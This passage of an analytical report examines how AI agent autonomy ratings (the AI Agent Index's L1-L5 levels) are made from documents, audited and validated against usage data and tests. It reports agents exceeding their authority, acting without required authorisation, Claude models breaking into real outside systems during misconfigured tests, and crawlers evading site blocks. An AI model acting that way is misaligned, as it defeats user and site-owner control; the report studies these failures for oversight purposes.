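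The drop in 2025 is harder to interpret because the indicators, the companies and the sources all changed. Many of the new indicators require more detail, so a company that disclosed as much as before could lose points. Several require the five largest sources of a particular kind of training data, and another requires a full classification of risks where two older ones required descriptions.

Scores fell by about 17 points overall, and the new companies don't explain the whole fall. Six companies that the index had scored in 2024 lost 15.5 points on average, with losses ranging from 2 to 37. The change in who gathered the information doesn't explain it all either. When the researchers had to gather it themselves, Mistral lost 37 points but Anthropic lost only 5. Meta lost 29 despite submitting a report.

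The clearest evidence of a real decline is that some companies stopped disclosing particular facts. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions involved in training its model in 2024, but not in 2025. To measure the decline properly, someone would have to score the 2025 information on the old indicators as well.

Wan and colleagues also found that companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher. The three top scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all wrote one, while the three lowest, Mistral, Midjourney and xAI, did not. A company that values openness is more likely to write a report, so the reports may not have caused the whole difference. But a company writing a report answers the index's exact questions, while a researcher has to search many pages for the answers and may miss some.

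Whenever Staufer and colleagues' coders recorded "None found" for a product, the result depended partly on how hard they had looked. Wan and colleagues found that AI agents noticeably improved the search, though people still had to review each result.

### Documents and outside observation

Outsiders can sometimes check a developer's account by watching what its software does. Perplexity publishes the names under which two of its programs visit websites, PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User, so that site owners can recognise and block them. Cloudflare, which protects websites from unwanted traffic, reported in 2025 that Perplexity was also using undeclared crawlers with generic signatures to evade such blocks.

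According to Staufer and colleagues, Perplexity replied that AI assistants "work just like a human assistant" when they fetch a page for a user, so robots.txt restrictions shouldn't bind them. That argument is about which rules should apply, not whether an undeclared program visited a site. A coder can't determine the latter from a list of declared programs, because the list could be accurate but incomplete.

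The case concerns Perplexity's crawlers rather than its Comet browser, whose requests appear to come from the user's own internet connection. In a similar dispute over Comet, Amazon threatened Perplexity with legal action because the browser did not identify itself as an agent.

The Index's coders found comparable differences for other companies.

| Software | The developer's account | Outside reports |
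|---|---|---|
| Perplexity's crawlers | Two declared names | Undeclared crawlers with generic signatures |
| Anthropic's crawlers | Three declared names; they respect robots.txt | Very heavy crawling, and some apparent disregard of sites' preferences |
| ChatGPT | Obeys robots.txt, though the rules "may not apply" to pages a user requests | Bots ignoring robots.txt |
| ChatGPT Agent | Signs every request cryptographically | Requests can also carry the generic label of a Chrome browser |

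Not all of these are contradictions. ChatGPT Agent can sign its requests and still look like Chrome to a website that doesn't check signatures. OpenAI's exception for pages that a user requests could explain some of the reports about ChatGPT. Even in these cases, the outside evidence shows site owners which signal to check.

The coders presented the developer's account alongside outside reports for web conduct, but not for autonomy. None of the explanations for the six autonomy levels mentions an outside test. This may be because site owners have server logs and a reason to publish them, while few people outside the company can observe how often an agent consults its user.

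Comet is an exception, because several outside organisations have described whether it asks for approval. They don't agree.

| Source | Basis | Does Comet ask before acting? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Index | Public material and some use of the product | The coder had not seen it ask |
| ICAI | Perplexity's announcement of new controls | Yes, before logging in or completing a purchase |
| Adversa AI | A security company's risk assessment | Not for each action, by default |

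According to ICAI's *Perplexity Introduces Enhanced Controls and Safeguards for Comet Assistant*, Comet needs explicit permission for sensitive steps, which would support L4. According to Adversa AI's *Perplexity Comet Agent Security Risks*, the consumer version by default carries out shopping transactions without approval for each action, which is closer to L5. The two accounts may describe different versions or settings. Both also rely on companies with an interest in the answer, since Perplexity wants people to trust Comet and Adversa AI sells security services.

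More ratings don't help if they use the same kind of source. AI Agent Store gives Perplexity's Comet 77 out of 100 for autonomy, but all six sources it lists are official. If Perplexity's pages are wrong about approvals, this rating will probably be wrong too.

Even outside descriptions of how Comet identifies itself need careful reading. The Index's coder cites reports that Comet sends the same user-agent string (the label that identifies a browser to a website) as Chrome. HUMAN Security's *Perplexity Comet* lists a Chrome-type string and headers specific to Perplexity. A site that checks only the string would treat Comet as an ordinary browser, but it might recognise Comet if it also checked the other headers.

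Source code could settle some of these questions for the seven products in the Index that have an open-source framework. But code needs interpretation too, as the disagreements among Cihon and colleagues' raters show.

### A small audit

No published audit appears to have checked whether the Index's products ask for approval, stop, and identify themselves as their developers say they do. Such an audit could include the standby-user test that Feng and colleagues proposed.

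Reviewers do test some of these products for purposes other than rating autonomy. G2's *HubSpot Breeze Customer Agent*, a page on a software review site, reports that the agent passed an average of 18.5 out of 50 standard tasks and scored 83% for accuracy and 69% for policy compliance. These results show that an outsider can test an enterprise agent on a fixed set of tasks.

An audit of the Index's claims could be fairly simple. A tester could ask each agent to buy something from a dummy shop and note whether it stops before paying. During a longer task, the tester could press the stop button and check whether the agent keeps acting. The tester could also send the agent to a website they control and check the server logs to see how it identifies itself. Staufer and colleagues give this last test as an example of the experiments they did not run.

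A single trial would often be enough to show that a document is wrong, but not that it is right. If an agent asks for approval in 20 purchases out of 20, the upper 95% confidence limit on how often it skips the request is still about 14%. Sixty trials without a skip would lower that limit to about 5%. The tester would also have to repeat the trials for each mode and after major updates.

### Rating from documents alone

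Testing 30 products this thoroughly takes money and access, which is one reason to rate them from documents. Some enterprise platforms require a contract, and an agent under test can damage real accounts. Reading documents costs less, and a small team can cover products it could not install.

Documents are also easy to check. A reader who doubts one of the Index's ratings can look at the same archived pages, but to check a test result they would have to trust the tester's notes or repeat the test on a product that may have changed. Published promises are useful too, because they give customers grounds to complain if the agent doesn't work as promised.

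Relying on public information alone is fair to developers only if they document their products equally well. It holds every developer to the same rules, and no company can improve its rating through a private briefing. But a large company with a team of technical writers leaves far fewer gaps in its documentation than a start-up whose product may be just as safe.

Documents are least reliable as evidence when a rating has consequences, because a developer can change its rating by editing a page or avoid an unfavourable one by leaving something out. Small changes in the evidence can greatly affect ratings, as they did in AgentStripes, where half the levels changed when the models received different files. Usage data would be harder to influence this way, but developers hold that data too.

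Raters could reasonably compromise by rating every product from documents and testing only those whose level depends on something the documents leave out or outsiders dispute. Claude Code's L4 would need little testing, because Anthropic itself describes the mode that justifies it. A few trial purchases with Comet could show whether L5 is wrong. Until someone makes them, "L4 if it asks before paying, otherwise L5" would be more informative than "L4-L5".

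## Do the ratings predict how systems behave?

No published study seems to compare agency ratings of real products with how independently those products work in use, so nobody can say with much confidence that an agent rated L4 does more on its own than one rated L2.

To test whether the ratings predict behaviour, coders would have to finalise them before anyone looked at how the systems behave. Otherwise, they might adjust a rating they were unsure of to fit what they had seen. Someone else would have to measure the behaviour, using different evidence. The study would also need enough products to distinguish a real relationship from chance, and the 30 in the AI Agent Index are probably too few.

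### The nearest studies

*AgentPulse* (2026) at least compares agents' benchmark scores with a separate measure, adoption. Across 50 agents, the two were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.05). But this isn't evidence about whether agency ratings predict behaviour, because it compares capability with popularity.

Presgraves (2026), in *The Autonomous Agency Scale*, rated six systems from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions, once for periods when a user is engaged and once for idle periods. Claude Code averaged 2.29 when engaged and 0.57 when idle. The idle ratings imply that Claude Code should do nothing between tasks without a schedule or other trigger, which anyone could check. Presgraves scored it and four other systems mainly from documentation and calls those scores provisional until someone has observed the systems for longer.

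The remaining system, a companion called Airi, got the highest scores after about eleven months of observation. Presgraves developed Airi and was the only rater, a conflict of interest disclosed in the paper. Airi's scores also can't be validated against its behaviour in those eleven months, because they summarise that behaviour.

Capability scores are easy to substitute for measures of behaviour because so many exist. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) defines an agent's autonomy as the most complex task it can complete at a chosen success rate. Lassiter and Bent say that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, but they recommend measuring how much user involvement an agent requests.

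An agent can be good at its tasks and still not stop when it should. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) describes work by Rabanser and colleagues on three prominent deployment failures. Each agent was judged capable in internal assessments but went ahead when a necessary condition had not been met. Even a rating that perfectly predicted success on benchmarks might not have predicted these failures.

### What people let Claude Code do

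Anthropic's usage study from February 2026 still gives the best view of autonomy in ordinary work. The median Claude Code turn stayed near 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, before falling somewhat. The rise was smooth across model releases, so better models probably don't explain all of it. A rating on the L1 to L5 scale could have stayed the same, because an agent can be at L4 whether it works alone for 25 minutes or 45.

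Differences between users were also large. The table combines that study with Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026.

| Measure | Less experienced users | More experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |
| Agent's actions for each prompt | About 5 | About 12 |

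For approvals and interruptions, experience means the number of past sessions. For actions, it means how much the user seemed to know about the task, which Claude judged from the transcript.

Experienced users used automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Anthropic's explanation is that people who approve every step rarely need to interrupt, while people who let the agent work on its own intervene when something goes wrong. A researcher who measured autonomy by automatic approval would conclude that experienced users allow more of it, but one who counted interruptions could conclude the opposite. A product's rating might predict one of these measures and not the other.

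The difference in actions per prompt is also hard to interpret, because experts bring different work. In the raw figures, experts get more than twice as many actions per prompt as novices. After adjusting for the kind of work, its value, the model and a few other factors, Anthropic found about 9% more actions for each of the four steps from novice to expert, which compounds to roughly 40%.

In a typical session, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. This division of labour resembles L2, which is within the AI Agent Index's rating of "L1-L4". But that range would also cover a product whose users approved every command, or one whose users nearly always left it to work alone. Because almost any pattern of use short of L5 would fit, the rating is very hard to refute and not much use as a forecast.

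The reasons Claude Code stopped are more informative, because the boundary between L3 and L4 depends on them. In Anthropic's February study, 35% of stops were to offer a choice between approaches and 13% were to clarify a request, both typical of L3. Another 12% were for missing credentials or access and 11% were for approval or confirmation, which are typical of L4. On this evidence, Claude Code consulted its users more often than it needed them to unblock it. However, Claude classified the reasons itself, and the figures probably leave out routine permission prompts, which would otherwise appear far more often.

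The differences between users may not be limited to Claude Code. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), developers rated how much autonomy they gave coding agents in 11 activities, such as planning and testing. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in their answers, and differences between activities only 2.1%. Most of the remaining variation could be measurement error or individual developers treating particular activities differently. Specifying the task in a rating would therefore improve its predictions less than one might expect, at least for how much autonomy developers say they give agents.

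A rating could still predict a product's average behaviour, since differences between individual users tend to cancel out. This works only if the products being compared attract similar users. If experienced programmers prefer one coding agent and beginners another, the first will appear more autonomous even if their designs are identical.

### Newer figures

Anthropic published newer data in August 2026, when it announced the change to Claude Code's default. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips nearly all permission checks. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 20% and 40% above, which come from an earlier period and group automatic approval by how experienced users were. Users who hadn't chosen the mode that skips checks didn't always approve actions manually either, because nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule letting some shell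 commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

Users rejected 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. They therefore seem to be really involved when they review a plan, but often not when they approve a command. This is modest evidence for the L1 to L5 scale, which distinguishes consulting a user about the work from asking for a yes or no.

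Anthropic also compared harm in sessions with manual approval and sessions in auto mode, using a model to grade sessions that a safety system had flagged between May and June 2026. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Most coders would give auto mode the higher autonomy level, so a higher rating would have gone with less frequent harm in these sessions.

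But the percentages apply only to flagged sessions. If the system flagged 1% of all manual sessions and 3% of all auto-mode sessions, the overall rates of detected harm would be about 0.06% for manual and 0.07% for auto mode, making auto mode look slightly worse. Users also chose their modes, perhaps according to how risky the work was. Anthropic's comparison is a good reason not to assume that higher autonomy ratings predict more harm, but it can't establish that they predict less.

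### A million tool calls

Claude Code is only one product, so Anthropic's February study also looked at agents that other companies had built on its models. Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls and had Claude score each from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk. A higher autonomy score meant that the agent seemed to be operating more independently rather than following explicit instructions. Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged the scores in each group.

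| What the agent was doing | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the health of a computer system | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Sending reminders about meetings | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Releasing bug fixes to live web applications | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 3.2 | 4.4 |

These groups come from the extremes of the two scales, so they can't show how autonomy and risk are related in general, but they do show that a simple task can score high for autonomy. For example, an agent needs little planning to send meeting reminders, but it can send them without anyone asking each time. A single rating of "how agentic" such a system is would have to combine its high autonomy with its low goal complexity.

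The evidence from the wider sample is mixed on whether agents with harder goals also work more independently. People were involved in some way in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks and 67% of those on complex ones, which suggests more independence on harder tasks. In Claude Code, however, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

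Anthropic gave Claude no rigid criteria for the ten levels and relied on its general judgement. The researchers therefore recommend using the scores to compare actions and giving little weight to any single score. They validated Claude's classifications against internal data where they could, but privacy rules prevented them from inspecting the underlying customer data by hand. They report no agreement coefficient for the autonomy scores in the main text.

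It does describe one manual check of Claude's reports, on whether a person was involved in a call. Claude was nearly always right when it reported that nobody was involved, but it sometimes reported that someone was involved when nobody was. For example, it might mistake a message that the agent was moderating for an instruction from a user. The overall estimate that 73% of calls had a human in the loop is therefore probably too high. If Claude made the same mistake when scoring autonomy, some of those scores are too low.

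The sample also covers only one provider's models, and it counts calls instead of agents. An agent that makes 100 calls to finish a task has 20 times the weight of one that makes five, which is partly why software engineering accounts for nearly half the sample. Some calls probably came from tests. Anthropic had no reliable way to join separate calls into sessions, so it couldn't tell how long these agents worked between human decisions. The published groups don't identify products, so outsiders can't match the scores with the Index's ratings.

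### Other behaviour the ratings might predict

The assisted evaluation that Feng and colleagues propose would measure something closer to the L1 to L5 scale. A standby user, who can be a person or another AI agent, records the help given in each round. Reaching L1 takes five rounds, so Feng and colleagues suggest saving money by starting at the level the evaluator expects. This would be a mistake in a validation study if the expectation came from the rating under test.

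The procedure could also misclassify agents that ask for help but don't always wait for it, such as ChatGPT Agent. In the first round, when the standby user gives no help, it might ask several questions and finish the task anyway. It would then count as L5, although the Index put it at L2-L4. An evaluator should therefore record how much help the agent requests as well as how much it needs.

A simpler criterion is whether an agent asks before taking a consequential action. The test has to let the agent act, because all ten models in DelegationBench asked less often when carrying out tasks than when judging proposed actions. Pochampally also describes AuthorizationBench, which tested four models in three agent harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools). The agents exceeded their authority in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs, and agents that asked the user first exceeded it less often.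 Researchers could run similar tests on finished products and check whether those rated L4 or L5 exceed their authority more often than the rest.

Incident records are easier to collect but much harder to interpret. Staufer and colleagues found known incidents or reported security concerns for eight of the Index's 30 products: two of the five browser agents, three of the 12 chat products and three of the 13 enterprise platforms. The share is highest for browser agents, which the Index also describes as highly autonomous. But with so few products, one more affected chat product would narrow the gap, and one fewer affected browser agent would make the browser agents' share the lowest of the three.

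The number of known incidents also depends on how popular a product is and how closely people examine it. ChatGPT, rated only L1-L2, has a known incident, while Browser Use, rated L5, has none listed. ChatGPT has far more users, and a security researcher who finds a flaw in it can expect more attention. Developers who offer bug bounties may also receive more reports, because they pay people to find problems. To compare products fairly, researchers would need to count incidents per task, put similar effort into finding them in each product, and separate an agent's own mistakes from attacks on it.

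Action scope is hard to predict from a product's description because it depends on where the agent runs. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* notes that the same agent can reach different data on a company laptop than on a personal phone. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Their instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet.

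### How much a 30-product study could show

Even if ratings did predict behaviour, a study of the Index's products could easily miss it. Suppose that true autonomy and true independence in use have a correlation of 0.6 across products, which would be a fairly strong relationship. Errors in measuring either one make the observed correlation smaller:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of ratings × reliability of behaviour measure)

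Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between products. A reasonable guess for the ratings is 0.54, the average of the five kappas from Cihon and colleagues, though kappa isn't quite the same quantity and their raters read code instead of documentation. If the behaviour measure has a reliability of 0.8 and the true correlation is 0.6, the expected observed correlation is 0.6 × √(0.54 × 0.8), or 0.39.

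With 30 products and an observed correlation of 0.39, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.04 to 0.66, which is too wide to tell a strong relationship from a negligible one. If the true correlation were 0.39, a study of that size would also have about a 40% chance of finding no statistically significant relationship. Reducing that chance to 20% would take about 50 products.

Researchers sometimes correct for unreliability by dividing the observed correlation by the square root in the formula. Here that would raise 0.39 back to 0.6, but it would also widen the interval, to between 0.06 and 1. Better ratings would help more than a correction. If three coders independently rated every product and the researchers averaged their ratings, reliability should rise from 0.54 to about 0.78, provided the coders' errors were independent.

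The Index's admission rules create a further problem, known as restriction of range. If every product in a study is highly agentic, there are few differences in agency left to predict anything with. When the admitted products' ratings have a standard deviation u times that of all candidates, an original correlation r becomes

ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

If the ratings vary half as much among admitted products, u is 0.5 and the correlation falls from 0.39 to 0.21.

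| Situation | Correlation to expect | 95% interval with 30 products |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect measurement | 0.60 | 0.31 to 0.79 |
| Three coders per product | 0.47 | 0.14 to 0.71 |
| One coder per product | 0.39 | 0.04 to 0.66 |
| One coder, ratings half as varied | 0.21 | −0.16 to 0.53 |

Detecting a correlation of 0.21 with 80% probability would take about 175 products. One half is only an illustrative value, because nobody has published ratings of the rejected candidates. The restriction may be milder for autonomy, since the Index's levels still run from L1 to L5. It could be more severe for goal complexity and action scope, where every product had to pass a minimum and the Index published no graded scores.

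Two other problems could make the ratings look more predictive than they are. If testers know a product's rating, they may interpret an ambiguous pause as a request for approval in an L3 product but as a fault in an L5 one. Also, nearly all the Index's products run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so two products may behave alike because they share a model. The 30 products therefore provide less independent evidence than the formula assumes.

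### A feasible validation study

A better study could start with about 60 of the Index's original 95 candidate products, including some that were excluded as insufficiently agentic. With three coders per product and the same assumptions as above, the expected correlation would be 0.47, with an interval from 0.25 to 0.65. The study could rule out a correlation of zero, but the strength of the relationship would still be uncertain.

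The coders would rate two configurations of each product: the default and the most autonomous one that an ordinary user could set up. They would work independently from the same archived pages and give each configuration one level for autonomy, one for goal complexity and one for action scope, with no ranges allowed. The team would publish the levels before testing began.

Different people would then run each product on perhaps 20 tasks, such as buying an item, reorganising a shared folder and replying to a customer, using dummy accounts. Three attempts at each task would make 3,600 runs for the default configurations alone. Where possible, software should record what happened, since testers can't avoid knowing which product they are using. The testing should finish within a few weeks of the coding, before many of the products change.

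| Rating | Behaviour it should predict |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Share of consequential actions taken without asking; actions between human inputs |
| Goal complexity | Number of dependent subtasks completed from one instruction |
| Action scope | Number and kind of dummy systems the agent can change |

The study should count only runs in which the agent gets far enough to face the decision being tested. A shopping agent that can't find the checkout page never has the chance to buy something without permission, and counting that run as good behaviour would make an incompetent agent look cautious.

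Each rating should also predict the behaviour it is meant to describe better than it predicts other behaviours. If the autonomy level predicted how many subtasks an agent completed but not how often it asked for approval, it would be measuring capability rather than autonomy. The researchers should also check whether the levels predict behaviour better than simpler information does, such as the product's type and underlying model. If knowing that a product is a browser agent predicts its behaviour just as well as knowing that it is at L4, companies don't need to rate it.

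A smaller study could compare two modes within each of ten products, which would be enough to see whether the higher-rated mode usually asks the user less often. The model and most of the software would stay the same, so they couldn't explain the difference. But a positive result would show only that ratings can order the modes of one product, which is easier than comparing different products such as Claude Code and Comet.

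Tests with dummy accounts can't show how people use a product at work. Researchers need logs for that, which can come from sources other than developers. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, for example, combined Claude Code telemetry with data from GitHub. Companies that use several agents could collect similar records and publish aggregate figures without revealing their employees' prompts. The most useful figures would be the share of sessions in each mode and the number of actions between human inputs, measured the same way for every product.

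### Permitted autonomy

A defender of the ratings could reply that they were never meant to predict typical use, since Feng and colleagues define autonomy by how an agent is designed. A rating could then describe a system accurately without predicting how people use it. For example, "L1-L4" could mean that Claude Code permits anything from L1 to L4, whatever its users usually choose.

Anthropic's researchers use "autonomy" differently. In their February study, it depends on the model, the user and the product together, and is "not a fixed property of a model or system." Neither definition is wrong, but a rating based on the first may not measure autonomy in the second sense.

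The reply holds for claims about what a product allows. A security team can learn from the "L4" in Claude Code's rating that an employee could let it edit files and run commands without approving each step. This is true even though the median turn is short and many users keep approvals on. Likewise, the Index's description of enterprise platforms as capable of running L5 agents can be correct even if most customers never build one.

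Ratings of permitted autonomy don't show how much people delegate or which products cause more harm. The Index's home page says autonomy levels are rising, which could mean that new products permit more, that people use them more freely, or both. The ratings could support at most the first. TrustX ARC treats L5 as a sufficient reason for the top risk tier. That rule needs either an argument that the mere possibility of unsupervised operation justifies the precaution, or evidence that agents at L5 do more damage.

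Even a claim that a system asks permission before acting can be false. According to *Designing for Doubt*, Rabanser and colleagues evaluated 14 models over 18 months and found that acting without required authorisation was among the most persistent failures, although accuracy improved substantially. If a product's only safeguard is an instruction to ask first, the model may not follow it. A coder who rates the product L4 because of that instruction has recorded what the developer intended, but the product may behave like L5 in some runs.

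If an agent is certified as never exceeding L4, testers should check that kind of claim by looking for cases in which the agent takes a consequential action without approval, not by calculating a correlation. They can do this for a single product, without waiting for a study of 60 products.
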